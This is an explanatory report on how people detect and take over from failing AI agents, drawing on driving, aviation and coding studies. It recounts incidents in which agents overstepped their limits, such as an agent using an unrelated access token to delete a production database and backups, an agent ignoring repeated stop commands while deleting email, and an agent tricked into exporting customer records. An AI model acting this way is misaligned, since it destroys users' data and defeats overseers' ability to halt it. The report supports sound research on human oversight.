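# Training people to take over from failing AI agents under time pressure

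## What it means to take over from an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself, such as editing files, running commands or using websites. Its overseer is the person responsible for watching it and stepping in when needed. Takeover is the change from the machine doing the task to the person doing or redirecting it. Engineers and psychologists have studied such changes of control for decades, first in industrial plants and cockpits and later in cars that drive themselves for part of a journey. Most evidence on training for takeover therefore comes from pilots and drivers. The few studies of people overseeing AI agents are recent, and hardly any test training.

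Suppose that a small online shop asks an agent to move its customer records into a new database. An engineer starts the job and keeps the agent's log open beside other work. The agent copies the records, counts them, reports that the counts match and begins to delete the old tables. Eleven tables in, the engineer sees that the "new" database is the test copy, which the company wipes every night. Nine tables remain, and another one disappears every few seconds. The engineer now has five things to do:

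1. Notice that something is wrong. No error message has appeared, and the counts really did match.
2. Hold the agent, so that the damage stops growing.
3. Understand the state of the work: which tables are gone, whether the copies are complete, when tonight's wipe runs.
4. Decide whether to correct the instructions and let the agent go on, or to take the job away from it.
5. Act, in this case by getting the copied records somewhere safe before midnight.

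The steps overlap in practice, and someone whom the failure catches off guard has to cope with the surprise while going through them.

Holding an agent involves less than taking over from it. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes control of the task environment or of steps in the agent's workflow. Even an interruption requires a choice, because the agent may be in the middle of an action. It can abort at once, finish the current step or roll back. In the shop's case, aborting at once might leave a table half deleted.

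The last step also differs from taking the wheel of a car, because the person may restart the agent instead of taking direct control. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. One found that an agent given fresh context mid-run "doesn't get back on track", so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. The person may also hand control back to the agent. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures this with a "handback rate", based on whether the agent takes at least one more action after the person steps in.

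Real takeovers break down at every one of these steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents by what went wrong between the system and the people around it. Of the 242 incidents in which the agent was leading the work, 38 involved an error that escaped notice, 54 a visible failure that left no time to intervene, 17 a failed attempt to stop the agent or hand over control, and 20 a result that people could not repair. An incident can count in more than one of these categories, and the counts cover only incidents that reached public databases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

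A coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in about nine seconds. In another incident, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and repeatedly sent it stop commands from her phone, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and killed the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

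### Some terms

A takeover request is a signal from the machine that the person must take control. The term comes from driving. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* explains that the driver of a "Level 3" car may let the car drive but must resume driving when the system sends such a request.

A silent failure is a fault that triggers no alarm, error message or failed check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such faults for an experiment with 36 programmers. The agent's code broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input, but still passed the checks that the programmers had to run before submitting it. In the shop's database, the matching counts hid the fault in the same way.

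Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Here the engineer would know that tables are disappearing, that the only other copies are in a database that is wiped every night, and that the records will be gone by morning. A mental model is a person's more general working idea of how the machine behaves and where it fails, for instance that this agent tends to confuse test systems with live ones. An engineer who has just come back from lunch may have an excellent mental model of the agent but no situation awareness.

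Two numbers describe how well someone spots trouble. The hit rate is the share of real faults the overseer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work the overseer wrongly stops. Neither means much alone, since a person who halts every run scores 100 percent on both. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instructs its supervisor, which is another AI model, that breaking a run that was going to succeed counts against it, and so does letting the agent make a mistake.

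### Three ways of overseeing an agent

An overseer can approve each step before the agent takes it, watch the agent work and interrupt when needed, or review the work afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists much the same options under the names in-the-loop approval checkpoints, on-the-loop monitoring and batch review.

Approval never requires a sudden takeover, because the agent waits while the person decides. Its weakness is that people can get into the habit of approving. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. The testers refused it 13.6 percent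 of the time, while an automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to either of these, as the testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

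Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person, which is about the closest it comes to a car's takeover request.

Watching and interrupting is the mode that requires sudden takeover, because the agent keeps acting while the person thinks. People seem to move towards this mode as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Few of these interruptions look like emergencies. The most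 common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

A person who interrupts an agent also may not have been watching it closely. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely followed an agent live. They glanced at the log, or grew suspicious when a run took unusually long. The sample is small and 12 of the 17 worked for one company, but other accounts are similar. Adomaitis reports that Sverker Janson, a colleague at the research institute RISE, can have seven agent terminals open at once. Such an interface gives no real view of what each agent is doing. Someone working this way is more on call than on watch, and when an agent fails, they haven't followed what led up to it.

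The same developers discussed review afterwards more than any other form of oversight. It involves no takeover, since the agent has already finished. It works well for code changes that are not yet in use, but it comes too late for actions that nobody can reverse. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to production databases as examples, and argues that review alone is insufficient where such actions leave an unacceptable risk. Irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do. When Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million agent actions, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. But a long run contains many actions, and a single irreversible one can cause harm that later review cannot undo.

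### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why people take over badly is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and step in when it fails. Doing this depends on abilities that people acquire and keep by running the process themselves.

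Skills deteriorate when people do not use them, and manual skill goes first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. The operator also takes over when something is wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling, which takes more skill than normal running.

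Operators' knowledge of the process also declines. People recall well what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. They do not retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

Operators also need a current understanding of what the process is doing, which she called working storage and later writers mostly called situation awareness. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once doesn't have time for this and has to act on minimal information.

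Monitoring does not fill the gap. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when they fail. If the plant uses a computer because it decides faster and on more information than people can, the operator also cannot check its decisions in real time.

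She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies more than set responses.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument that draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies it to AI agents. Some parts carry over better than others, and the point about knowledge fits well. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer who wanted to change something like a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out code that an agent had written. Thirteen of the 17 developers interviewed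 had programmed for seven years or more, so today's overseers may also be relying on skills they learned by writing code themselves.

The half-hour limit on attention applies less well to AI agents, because it concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas an agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Fine manual control hardly matters when taking over consists of typing.

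### Cars, airliners and agents

| | Level 3 car | Airliner on autopilot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises the alarm | Usually the car, with a takeover request | Warning systems or the pilots | Often only the overseer; sometimes a failed check or a question from the agent |
| Can the person pause it? | Only by stopping in traffic | No, someone must keep it flying | Usually, if the stop command works |
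| How fast harm comes | Seconds | Seconds near the ground, often minutes at cruising height | Seconds for a deletion, weeks for a hidden bug |
| What people can undo | Nothing after a crash | A wrong setting, if they catch it early | Most edits, given backups; not payments or sent emails |
| Training for takeover | Seldom any beyond a driving licence | Training on the aircraft type and regular simulator sessions | Often none |

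Cars differ in how much warning they give. A Level 3 Mercedes-Benz gives the driver 10 seconds, according to *Willingness to take responsibility*. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* counted down 30 seconds and then came to a stop. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* tested two real cars at the limits of their lane-keeping, and the cars gave a warning only about half a second before they left the lane.

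These differences limit what evidence from driving and aviation can show about agents. Driving researchers usually measure takeover time from an alarm. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives the accepted definition as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Such experiments measure what people do once they know they are needed. An agent's overseer often has to discover this without being told, and the driving studies offer little evidence about that first step.

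Pausing matters even more. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and inexpensive, but noted that someone must stabilise some machines instead, such as an aircraft in flight. Most agents can simply be stopped. Once the engineer in the shop has halted the deletions, the remaining three steps are ordinary desk work with a midnight deadline. Results on how pilots and drivers perform in their first seconds of control therefore apply mainly to noticing and holding. They apply to the whole takeover only where the stop fails, or where halting the job itself does harm, as it might with a half-finished payment run.

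Some failures happen too fast for a person to take over, and training cannot help with them. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, less than the ten that the Mercedes driver gets, and no alarm sounded at the start. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought that nobody should build the process.

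The people who take over also differ. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of machines with a fixed function, while the users of agents are often ordinary people who hand over open-ended tasks in everyday language. Like those users, drivers have little special training, but taking over a car mostly means steering and braking. Pilots do more of the diagnosis that an agent's overseer has to do, but they have years of professional instruction and can rehearse a known list of failures. Nobody can draw up such a list for a general-purpose agent. A training method that helps both drivers and pilots is more likely to help overseers than one that has worked only in cars or only in cockpits.

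## How long a takeover needs and how long the agent leaves

Whether a takeover can succeed depends on two durations. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the person's first deliberate control action. The time budget runs from the same request to the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. If the takeover time is longer than the time budget, the person is too late, however well they act.

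A driver who has grabbed the wheel may not be steering yet, so a "deliberate control action" needs a threshold. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, uses a common one, which is turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 percent of its travel. Some researchers stop timing earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel. The time this takes hardly varies between situations, and the movement may be little more than a reflex, so it shows little about whether the driver is ready.

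In a car, the time budget is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed. A stationary lorry 233 metres ahead leaves 7 seconds at 120 km/h and 10.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) compared 36 simulator studies. When there was no takeover request, it counted time from the moment the danger becomes visible in the simulated scene. This starting point suits most failures of AI agents. For the shop's engineer, the count starts when the name of the test database first appears in the agent's log, whether or not the engineer is looking at it.

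### How long drivers take

The most cited figures come from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 takeover cases. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, with cases ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each case is the mean for a group of drivers, so individual times must vary at least as much.

Takeover times vary partly with traffic. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Times recorded in real cars can be much shorter, averaging only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' records. Manufacturers' test drivers are usually employees whose job is to watch the road, which may explain much of the difference from volunteers who were reading or playing a game in a simulator.

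People also take longer to take over when they have more time. In a 2024 experiment, drivers took 2.07 seconds on average with a budget of 3 seconds, 2.98 with 7 seconds and 3.47 with 11, though the average fell to 3.08 with 15. Soares and colleagues found the same general pattern across their simulator studies. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how much time people think they have, and a short one is not always good. Drivers under severe time pressure tend to overreact, for example by braking or swerving too hard, so training that shortens takeover time helps only if they still drive as well.

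### Why the average misleads

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers take over quickly but some take much longer. A time budget based on the average is too short for these slower drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form an ordinary bell curve. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithms 0.6. Then:

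- The mean is 2.5 × e^(0.6²/2), or 3.0 seconds.
- The 95th percentile, the time within which 95 percent of drivers respond, is 2.5 × e^(1.645 × 0.6), or 6.7 seconds.
- The mean lies 0.3 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and about 38 percent of the curve lies beyond that point.

A car that allowed exactly the mean takeover time would therefore give drivers too little time in about 38 percent of takeovers. It would have to allow more than twice the mean to give 95 percent of drivers enough time.

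The same arithmetic matters for judging training. Suppose one course makes everybody 20 percent faster, while another leaves the median takeover time unchanged but reduces the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times from 0.6 to 0.4.

| Invented example | Mean | 95th percentile | Drivers slower than 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.0 s | 6.7 s | 12% |
| Everybody 20 percent faster | 2.4 s | 5.4 s | 6% |
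| Same median, narrower spread | 2.7 s | 4.8 s | 4% |

The first course looks better if a study reports only mean takeover times, but fewer drivers take over too late after the second. Evaluations of takeover training should therefore report the slowest times as well as the mean. For someone overseeing an agent that can delete a database, the slowest times are nearly all that matters.

### Setting the budget

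Even 6.7 seconds would be too short in practice. Takeover time ends with the first real movement of the wheel or pedal, and the driver then still has to get around the obstacle. Liang and colleagues therefore propose a rule:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time the designer adds in advance to cover the manoeuvre itself, allow for errors in the prediction and take some pressure off the driver. The prediction should fit the particular driver and situation, for instance by using cameras that track the driver's gaze and sensors in the steering wheel and pedals.

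One experiment compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. Many experiments with distracted drivers use a budget of 7 seconds. A 4-second buffer would leave 3 seconds of that for the takeover time, so 38 percent of the drivers in the invented example would again be late. Covering 95 percent of them would take a budget of 10.7 seconds.

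In the studies that *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* tabulates, the recommended budgets leave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The reviewers infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This estimate is weaker than it looks, because it depends on which budgets the experimenters tried. In eight of the eleven studies, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one, and several had compared only two budgets. Some might have recommended 12 seconds if they had also tested it.

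Longer budgets help only up to a point. The reviewers propose an upside-down U in which results improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, level off, and then slowly get worse. This proposal is qualitative and has not been fitted to data. The improvement is well supported. The later decline mostly concerns efficiency and comfort, although a driver who receives a request very early may also take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Preferences also differ, and in one study elderly drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15.

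The upper end of the curve matters less when the overseer can pause the agent. A long pause takes time and may try the overseer's patience, but a paused agent, unlike a stopped car, has no traffic behind it. The warning about false alarms still applies, since an overseer who has dismissed ten early alerts may dismiss the eleventh.

### Who manages in time

Given the same amount of time to take over, some people cope and others do not. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) used tests of individual ability to try to predict who would cope. They put 118 people aged 20 to 60 in a simulator and analysed the results from 113 of them.

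Each participant read a moving text on a side screen while the car drove itself along a dual carriageway at 110 km/h. After about six minutes the text stopped. Two seconds later the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle, and the car issued a takeover request. The driver had 8 seconds before reaching the stationary vehicle. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first entered the blind spot 3 seconds after the request, so the driver had only about 5 seconds after the text stopped to spot it and judge its speed.

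Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 did not. Most of those who failed hit the first of the faster cars. Of the 63 who succeeded, 41 gained time by stopping or slowing sharply, then moved over after both cars had passed. The other 22 moved over between the two cars.

The strongest predictor was spatial working memory, the ability to remember locations briefly. The researchers measured it by asking people to repeat a sequence of squares that lit up on a grid. A score one standard deviation higher, or two more squares, raised the odds of success by 56 percent. Skill at following a moving ball with a mouse raised the odds by 42 percent per standard deviation, and distance driven per year raised them by 24 percent. Age and years since passing the driving test did not help predict success.

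Surprisingly, people who were better at suppressing distractions and stopping a movement they had begun crashed more often. The researchers suggest that these drivers blocked out the traffic while reading and were then slow to stop reading. The researchers did not track eye movements, so this remains a guess.

The model classified 71 percent of the drivers correctly, a modest gain over the 56 percent that predicting success for everyone would have achieved. It missed 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed. The researchers chose it from 32,767 combinations of predictors, and none of the differences on single tests would remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to select drivers, let alone overseers of AI agents.

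The memory result fits the task well, since a driver in this scenario has to keep track of cars that are no longer in view. An overseer scrolling through a log likewise has to remember which files the agent changed several screens ago. But the study did not train anyone's memory, and a correlation cannot show that memory exercises would make takeovers safer. An interface that keeps a list of the changed files in view would reduce the memory load without training.

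### How much time AI agents leave

No collection comparable to Zhang's 520 cases seems to exist for people who oversee AI agents. The nearest substitute is Wang and colleagues' count of incidents in which time ran out. They classified 60 of their 695 incidents as "no timely intervention" and 42 as "intervention or handoff failure", meaning that an attempt to stop the system or hand over control failed.

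An agent was leading the work in 54 cases in the first category and 17 in the second, and only these matter for takeovers. The other six cases in the first category include a phone notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. Most of the others in the second involve chatbots that carried on after a user objected, such as companion bots that kept making sexual advances.

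Speed is also only one reason people had no chance to step in. In one of the 54 incidents, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The export needed no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left, so a faster overseer would have made no difference. The two repositories behind the incidents do not record how many actions came between the last human input and the harm, so nobody can calculate typical time budgets from them. That leaves individual cases, the best documented of which is PocketOS.

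### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent encountered a mismatch in its login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent then deleted the volume with a single command, which erased the live database and its regular backups.

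The nine-second figure comes from a post by Crane, which Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes. He calls the event "a 9-second API call", which suggests that the nine seconds cover only the command, not the search for the token. None of the published accounts gives the length of that search, although it was the only time when an alert reader of the log could have stepped in.

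Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching from his computer when it happened, and that he then began to get texts because systems were going down. He did not understand what he was seeing, and by the time he reacted to the consequences, the time budget had run out.

A quicker reaction during the nine seconds would almost certainly have failed too. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway's API carried out a deletion as soon as it received a valid request, with no way to undo it. The agent sent the command at the start of the nine seconds, so killing it two seconds later would not have stopped the deletion.

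Crane complains that there was no confirmation step, which would have given somebody the chance to refuse. That would not have guaranteed a refusal, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused a dangerous command. Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds. After the incident, the company extended the same delay to deletions by command. This gives an overseer two days to step in instead of almost no time, a gain far larger than practice could achieve.

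How much time there was to intervene also depends on the harm in question. Nobody could have prevented the outage once the command had gone out. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Crane still did not know whether the company could recover the data. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. In his post, Crane feared that the data was permanently lost, but Railway eventually recovered all of it because the copies lasted longer than he had reason to believe.

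### What a slow overseer costs

Some failures do their damage gradually, so there is no single deadline for taking over, and stepping in partway through can still limit the loss. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate, almost 480 a second, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved about 70 percent of them.

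The shop's database is a slower version of the same thing. Suppose that the agent takes one action every 5 seconds and that the engineer needs 90 seconds to understand what is wrong. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. If the agent keeps running, it takes 90 / 5 = 18 more actions while the engineer reads. Only nine tables remain, so the last one disappears after 45 seconds, halfway through the reading. If the engineer instead pauses the agent after 10 seconds, two more tables are gone and seven are left, and the remaining 80 seconds of reading cost nothing. (Whether a pause is the right choice depends on what the agent is in the middle of.)

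The same calculation gives a rough idea of the risk in ordinary agent work. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agent actions appear irreversible. If each action carries that chance independently, the probability of at least one irreversible action is 1.6 percent in two actions and about 13 percent in 18 (1 − 0.992^18). Both figures could be too low, because an agent that has already gone wrong may well be more dangerous than average.

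If the overseer can pause the agent, the time budget only has to cover noticing the problem, giving the stop command and waiting for it to take effect. The overseer can work out what the problem is afterwards. The Meta director's attempt to save her email failed at the last of these steps, which is easy to forget.

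## Noticing faults that raise no alarm, and practising with planted ones

Pausing an agent saves time only if the overseer has noticed a reason to pause it. A failed test or an error message makes a problem easy to notice, but a silent failure gives no signal. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers let most silent faults through, even though they had the code in front of them and could decide when they had checked enough.

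### What 36 programmers caught

Each programmer completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Every round contained one task with correct code, one with a silent fault and one whose code visibly failed. The instructions warned that the compulsory checks covered only basic functionality. Programmers could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

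The programmers found and fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent faults with usable results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), the programmer had rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI did not do detectably better than people who rarely did, so using agents a lot may not teach people to catch the agents' mistakes.

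Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairing the fault and testing the repair after finding it. But the successful programmers also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62 percent against 43 percent, which is consistent with reading and thinking. Still, telling overseers to take longer would probably help less than the five-minute gap would lead one to expect.

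### Where the checking broke down

Hardly anyone waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. The researchers followed each case through the logs to see how far the checking got, and their counts account for all 43 misses:

| What went wrong | Misses |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
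| A check aimed at a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A check that exposed the fault, but the programmer misread the result | 5 |
| The programmer recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the programmer never obtained evidence that could have revealed the fault. Closer attention would not have helped these programmers much unless it had also led them to run a different test.

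A task called BILLING shows what such a test looks like. The agent had to write a function that adds up what each member of a club owes. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges don't count at all. The faulty code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Here is what three possible tests would show, with invented amounts:

| Test, for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
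|---|---|---|
| A charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
| A charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

Sound and faulty code give the same answer on the second test, so passing it doesn't show whether the code handles refunds correctly. The test still looks careful because it covers one of the special cases in the instructions. Only the third test gives different answers for sound and faulty code. A programmer could also find the fault by reading the code.

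Nine of twelve programmers caught the fault in BILLING, more than on any other task. Only one of twelve caught the fault in CONFLICTS, where the function was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room. The faulty version also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. To expose the fault, a programmer had to think of testing that case.

It might be worth teaching people to ask, before running a check, what result a faulty version would give. If it would give the same result as a sound one, the check cannot detect that fault. In the shop's migration, the record counts would have matched in either the test database or the live one, but checking the server's name would have shown which it was. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any such lesson, but they suggest that the software could help by showing what a passed check establishes and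 pointing out requirements that nobody has tested.

### Whether the second round shows learning

The programmers resolved 10 of 36 silent faults (28 percent) in the first round. After seeing how their three solutions had done, they resolved 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the second.

The share of programmers who made an extra check barely changed, from about 92 percent in the first round to 91 percent in the second. But they interpreted the results better. In the first round, 11 of the 15 who produced evidence of the fault recognised it, and in the second, 19 of 20 did. More of them also aimed their checks at a specific risk in the second round, but that increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

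The experiment cannot show whether the feedback caused the improvement, because every participant received it. A group that saw no results might have improved just as much through practice with the tasks and the interface. Participants could also learn from the first-round results that the experiment included hidden faults. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The three kinds of task came in the same order in both rounds, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have guessed which task contained the silent fault.

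The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, so easier tasks in the second round are unlikely to explain the result. But they would have to withhold feedback from half of the participants to find out what it contributes.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

The most useful result for training is that programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent faults (50 percent) that came straight after a visible failure by the agent, but 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when one correct task came in between.

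If alertness fades this fast, a lesson at the start of the month will do little by itself. Overseers would need reminders spread through their work, because each success by the agent would make them less alert.

These samples are too small to rely on, though. The 11 tasks came from only six people. If we treat each task as independent, 1 in 11 is compatible with a true rate from under 1 percent to about 41 percent, and 12 in 24 with a rate from 29 to 71 percent.

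The two groups also worked largely on different tasks, and success ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. The researchers adjusted for this by comparing each result with the average for its task, and the difference remained statistically significant, but the adjustment was rough because each task had so few results. Silent faults that came after both a visible failure and a correct task were also always last in their round, when people may have been tired or in a hurry.

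Programmers caught 39 percent of silent faults before a visible failure and 40 percent after one, so having seen one earlier made no overall difference. The researchers call the fading suggestive, which seems right.

### Silent failures at the wheel

A driver who supervises a self-driving car faces a similar problem with far less time. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues put 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds in a simulator and analysed the results from 19. The car steered itself round a bend at about 18 mph, then began to drift without warning. Some drifts would have taken it off the road in just over 2 seconds and others in almost 20. The driver had to notice the drift and take over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

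As with takeover requests, drivers took longer when they had more time. Their average safety margin, meaning the time still left before the car would have crossed the edge of the road, roughly followed a straight line:

margin = 0.33 seconds + 0.36 × time budget

When a drift had a time budget of 2.2 seconds, people took over after about 1.1 seconds, and when the budget was 9.6 seconds, they took over after about 5.8. Each extra second of time budget added only about a third of a second of margin, because the rest passed before they took over. A fault that develops slowly is therefore safer than a sudden one, but by less than the extra time suggests.

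In some trials the drivers also had to count certain letters in a stream of spoken ones. This shortened their margin by about 0.1 seconds and made their first steering correction about 12 percent smaller. Such small changes matter when time is short. For a drift with a budget of 2 seconds, the researchers' statistical model predicts that the car leaves the road in 1.3 percent of failures without the listening task and 4.4 percent with it.

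The model attributes about 61 percent of the spread in safety margins to variation among the same person's responses, and about 35 percent to differences between people. If that holds more widely, selecting the quickest drivers would reduce late takeovers less than making every driver more consistent. However, the sample was small, and the experiment did not include any training.

Mole and colleagues regard their results as a best case. There was no traffic, the drivers were looking at the road, and the car drifted in all 192 trials, though sometimes only slightly. People who do not expect a failure respond later. The model predicts that if drivers took one second longer than these did, the car would leave the road in more than three quarters of cases where it stops steering on a typical rural or motorway bend.

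An overseer of AI agents rarely has such a strong reason to expect trouble. Even the programmers in the coding experiment had a silent fault in a third of their tasks and a visible failure in another third, and people would soon stop using an agent that failed that often.

### Why people miss rare faults

Psychologists have studied rare targets mostly in visual search, where people look for a weapon in an X-ray image, a tumour in a scan or a letter T among many Ls. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of the targets when at most a tenth of the images contain one. They miss a much smaller share when targets are common.

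Two explanations are possible. People might become worse at telling a target from a harmless item, or they might demand more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two measures:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Higher sensitivity means the person is better at telling whether something is there, and a higher criterion means they are more reluctant to say that it is.

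*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) was about 1.8 standard deviations higher than when roughly half the images contained one. Their sensitivity (how well they could tell whether a target was present) did not change reliably. The available data suggest the same is true of professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high, but the direction of the effect is well established.

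People may also give up sooner. Someone who has searched fifty images and found nothing has learned that there is rarely anything to find, so they spend less time searching the next one.

Feedback can make matters worse. Studies that told people after every image whether they had been right found larger shifts than studies that gave no feedback, probably because when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An overseer whose approvals nearly always turn out well may also be learning from ordinary work to expect no faults.

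The opposite shift also has a drawback. Suppose an overseer with a sensitivity of 2 watches 1,000 agent runs, of which 10 contain a fault.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Faults caught | Sound runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 5 of 10 | 23 of 990 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 7 of 10 | 66 of 990 |

If planted faults make trouble seem more common, they may move the overseer from the first row to the second. The overseer would then catch two more faults but stop 43 more sound runs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with an unnecessary stop. Training that raised sensitivity instead could catch more faults without the extra stops.

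### Meeting the machine's mistakes in training

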